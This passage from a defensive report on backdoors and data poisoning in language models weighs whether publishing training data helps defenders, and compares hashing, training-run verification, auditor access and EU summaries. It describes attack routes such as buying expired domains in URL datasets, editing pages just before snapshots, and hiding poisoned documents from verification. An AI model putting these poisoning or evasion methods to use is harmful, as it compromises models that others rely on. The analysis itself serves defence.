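If the three values are 60%, 50% and 40%, for example, the gain is 12 percentage points. If any of them is near zero, publishing does little for security, though it may have other benefits.

The released data should contain the poison if an outsider contributed it and the developer publishes the complete dataset. It will not contain the poison if the attacker edited the weights or removed the poison before release. The poison may also be missing if the backdoor came from a base model whose own data remains private.

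For fine-tuning datasets of a few thousand examples, searching the data probably finds more than testing the model alone. GradSentry found all the poison in its main tests, while on the hardest AuditBench models, no model-only tool did much better than ordinary chat. These results involve different planted behaviors, so they aren't directly comparable. Phantom Transfer shows that even a small dataset can be poisoned in a way that no tested filter detects reliably. The evidence is much weaker for pretraining corpora, because nobody has shown that a filter can find a few hundred poisoned documents of an unfamiliar kind among billions.

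Ten trillion tokens are far too many for people to read, but a well-funded auditor could afford to scan them with models, though the models may not recognize the poison. A classifier with a billion parameters would need about 2 × 10²² operations, or about 14,000 hours on one H100 processor at the speed assumed earlier. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $42,000. If each document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus has ten billion documents, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce ten million false alarms. A stronger model could then reread the flagged documents, which contain only about a thousandth of the text.

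Outsiders sometimes search public data and find serious problems. LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images, had been available for more than a year and a half when researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that it included hundreds of links to known child sexual abuse material. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline. The researchers could use existing databases of hashes of illegal images, but no such database exists for new poison.

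### Whether the data is easy to check

Researchers disagree about how useful the training data is. Hughes and colleagues say it is "easy" (their quotation marks) to check the data for backdoors, so defenders should assume the attacker covered their tracks, for example by deleting the poisoned examples after training. They add that an auditor outside the developer's organization may never have had the data. Boisvert and colleagues say instead that released datasets are too large and varied to inspect thoroughly in practice.

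The disagreement is partly about what "checking" means. Hughes and colleagues' description fits an investigator who already has a lead, since it is easy to find every example that contains a known phrase. Boisvert and colleagues' description fits a routine inspection, which has to find an unknown trigger among billions of documents. This is hard, and in their tests guardrail models missed most of the poison even in fairly small datasets.

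The argument that attackers will delete the evidence applies mainly to insiders and to people who publish their own poisoned models. Someone who contributes a few hundred examples to a public dataset can't delete them from copies that other people have already downloaded. Asking for the data is therefore more useful against outside contributors than against a dishonest developer. Hughes and colleagues' assumption is still sensible for designing model-only defenses, since many auditors won't have the data.

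Advocates of open data also have reasons beyond security. Projects such as Ai2's OLMo and Marin publish their data so that others can study how training shapes a model and reproduce the results. This has already helped research on defenses. Because OLMo's fine-tuning data was public, Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the share of it on each topic with what they found in the model's weights.

### What attackers gain from publication

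If a public dataset accepts contributions, attackers can submit poison to it. But a developer can publish a dataset without accepting contributions, or publish it only after training. Private datasets can also be poisoned, because they can include text from public websites.

Publishing the data also lets an attacker mix poison with the real clean examples, train a small model and check whether the backdoor works. This could help an attacker whose poison, like Clarke and colleagues', depends on similar clean data for its effect. If the developer also publishes its filters, the attacker can test the poison against them too.

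Experiments suggest that attackers often don't need published training data. Boisvert and colleagues don't assume that the attacker knows the full clean dataset, yet their attacks worked with as little as 2% of the examples poisoned. The attacker doesn't have to know the dataset's size either, since size hardly changed how much poisoned data Souly and colleagues needed. Keeping the data secret therefore seems to be a weak defense. Developers have stronger reasons to keep it private, including copyright, personal information and competition.

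A developer can reduce the attacker's advantage by publishing the dataset after training and keeping some of the current filter settings private. These steps make the attacker's tests less accurate but don't prevent them, because the next dataset will probably resemble the last one.

### Hashes and the changed-web-page attack

Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. The content at an address can change after the publisher has checked it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this. They bought expired domain names that appeared in such lists, which would have let them serve new content to anyone who downloaded the datasets later. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million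 images.

Cryptographic hashes prevent this substitution. The publisher lists each item's hash next to its address, and users discard any download that doesn't match. They also end up discarding files with harmless changes, such as an image the website has compressed again or a page with an updated date. Publishing the files themselves avoids this problem, but the publisher may not have the right to distribute them.

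Hashes don't show that the content was safe when the publisher collected it. Carlini and colleagues describe another attack, which targets datasets built from regular snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page just before the snapshot, so the poison enters the dataset even if an editor removes it from the site soon afterward, and the hash would match the poisoned page.

A developer can also publish one hash for the complete dataset before training begins. If it later releases a version with some examples removed, the hash will not match, which makes it harder to hide evidence after an incident. But the developer could have published the hash of one dataset and trained on another, so the hash alone does not prove that the model was trained on the hashed dataset.

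### Proof that a model came from the stated data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, try to make that connection. A developer following their approach keeps a record of the training run that a verifier can test:

1. The developer saves the data in the order of training, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. It commits to this record so that it can't change it later.
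2. The developer also commits to the random seed for the training run, so that it cannot try many seeds and choose a convenient one.
3. The verifier picks some segments of the run, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the weights. Small differences are acceptable because hardware is not perfectly repeatable.
4. The verifier measures how well different checkpoints predict the listed examples. Models temporarily memorize examples they have just seen, so the loss on an example should be unusually low soon after the model trained on it.

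The method is better at catching a developer that replaced much of its data than one that added a little poison. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 20 of them at random. If all the poison is in one segment, the verifier has only a 2% chance of picking it. If the poison is spread over 100 segments, the verifier has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them, but each contains so little poison that its effect on the weights might look like hardware noise.

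The memorization test has a similar gap. It can show that the model trained on the listed examples, but not that it trained on nothing else. A developer who listed all the clean data and left out 250 poisoned documents could pass. The verifier also needs the data and checkpoints, though these could go to an auditor instead of the public.

### Options between secrecy and full publication

Instead of publishing the data, a developer can let an outside auditor search it under a contract that protects private and copyrighted material. In the auditing game, the agents that did best could search the training data, which is some reason to think this would help. A useful contract would cover deletion logs, older versions of the dataset and data from every stage, because an auditor who sees only the current copy could miss examples that an insider removed. The public would have to trust the auditor's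 report.

**The EU's training-content summary.** The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, the summary lists the main types of data, the names of large public datasets and the most important web domains the company collected from, generally the top 10% by amount of content. If researchers find poison in a public dataset, the summaries can show which models may have used it. But nobody can search a summary for a trigger, and summaries are less useful against poison on small websites, which may not be listed.

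The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data and say where to get any that is public or for sale, but may withhold data it cannot legally share. A model can therefore meet the definition even if outsiders cannot inspect some of its training examples.

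| Option | Who can search the examples | Main weakness against poison |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor-only access | The auditor | Few people look, and the public can't repeat the search |
| EU summary | Nobody | It names sources but does not include the examples |
| Open Source AI Definition | Anyone, for the parts they can obtain | The withheld data may contain the poison |
| Full publication with hashes | Anyone | The developer may have trained on additional data |

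If a developer cannot publish all of its data, giving an auditor access and publishing a hash of the dataset seems the most useful option against poison. The auditor can search the examples, and the hash makes it possible to check later that the dataset has not changed.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose an insurance company wants an agent to handle 2,000 customer requests a month. Model A has open weights but private training data, and it completes 90% of the requests in a trial. Model B is fully open and completes 80%. Each failure costs the company $10 in staff time. Model B would fail on 200 more requests a month, so choosing it would cost an extra $24,000 a year.

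The team first downloads both models from their developers and compares the file hashes, because this takes little effort and doesn't require the training data. It then tests both models in the software that will run the agent. It doesn't count A's higher score as evidence of safety.

To estimate what B's data is worth, the team makes some rough assumptions for the first year. Each model has a 1-in-200 chance of a backdoor that would cost the company $2 million. Model-only defenses would catch 40% of such backdoors. Searching B's data would raise this to 60%, allowing for the chance that the published copy doesn't contain the poison. The search would cost $30,000.

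| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from undetected backdoors | 0.005 × 60% × $2 million = $6,000 | 0.005 × 40% × $2 million = $4,000 |
| Cost of searching the data | Not possible | $30,000 |
| Extra cost of failed requests | $0 | $24,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | $58,000 |

On these numbers, the team should choose A and spend some of the savings on limiting the damage from a backdoor. Pogorelec describes Microsoft guidance that recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, running its code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. If these measures cut the loss from a backdoor by 90%, the expected loss for A falls from $6,000 to $600. The measures also work whether the attacker poisoned the data or edited the weights.

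The answer changes if a successful backdoor attack would cost more than $54 million. Searching B's data reduces the expected loss by 20% × 0.005, or 0.1%, of that cost, and this reduction must exceed the extra $54,000. If a trustworthy group had already searched the data and published its results, the team would save the $30,000 and the threshold would fall to $24 million. If B also performed as well as A, the team should choose B, because it would get the benefit of the data at no extra cost.
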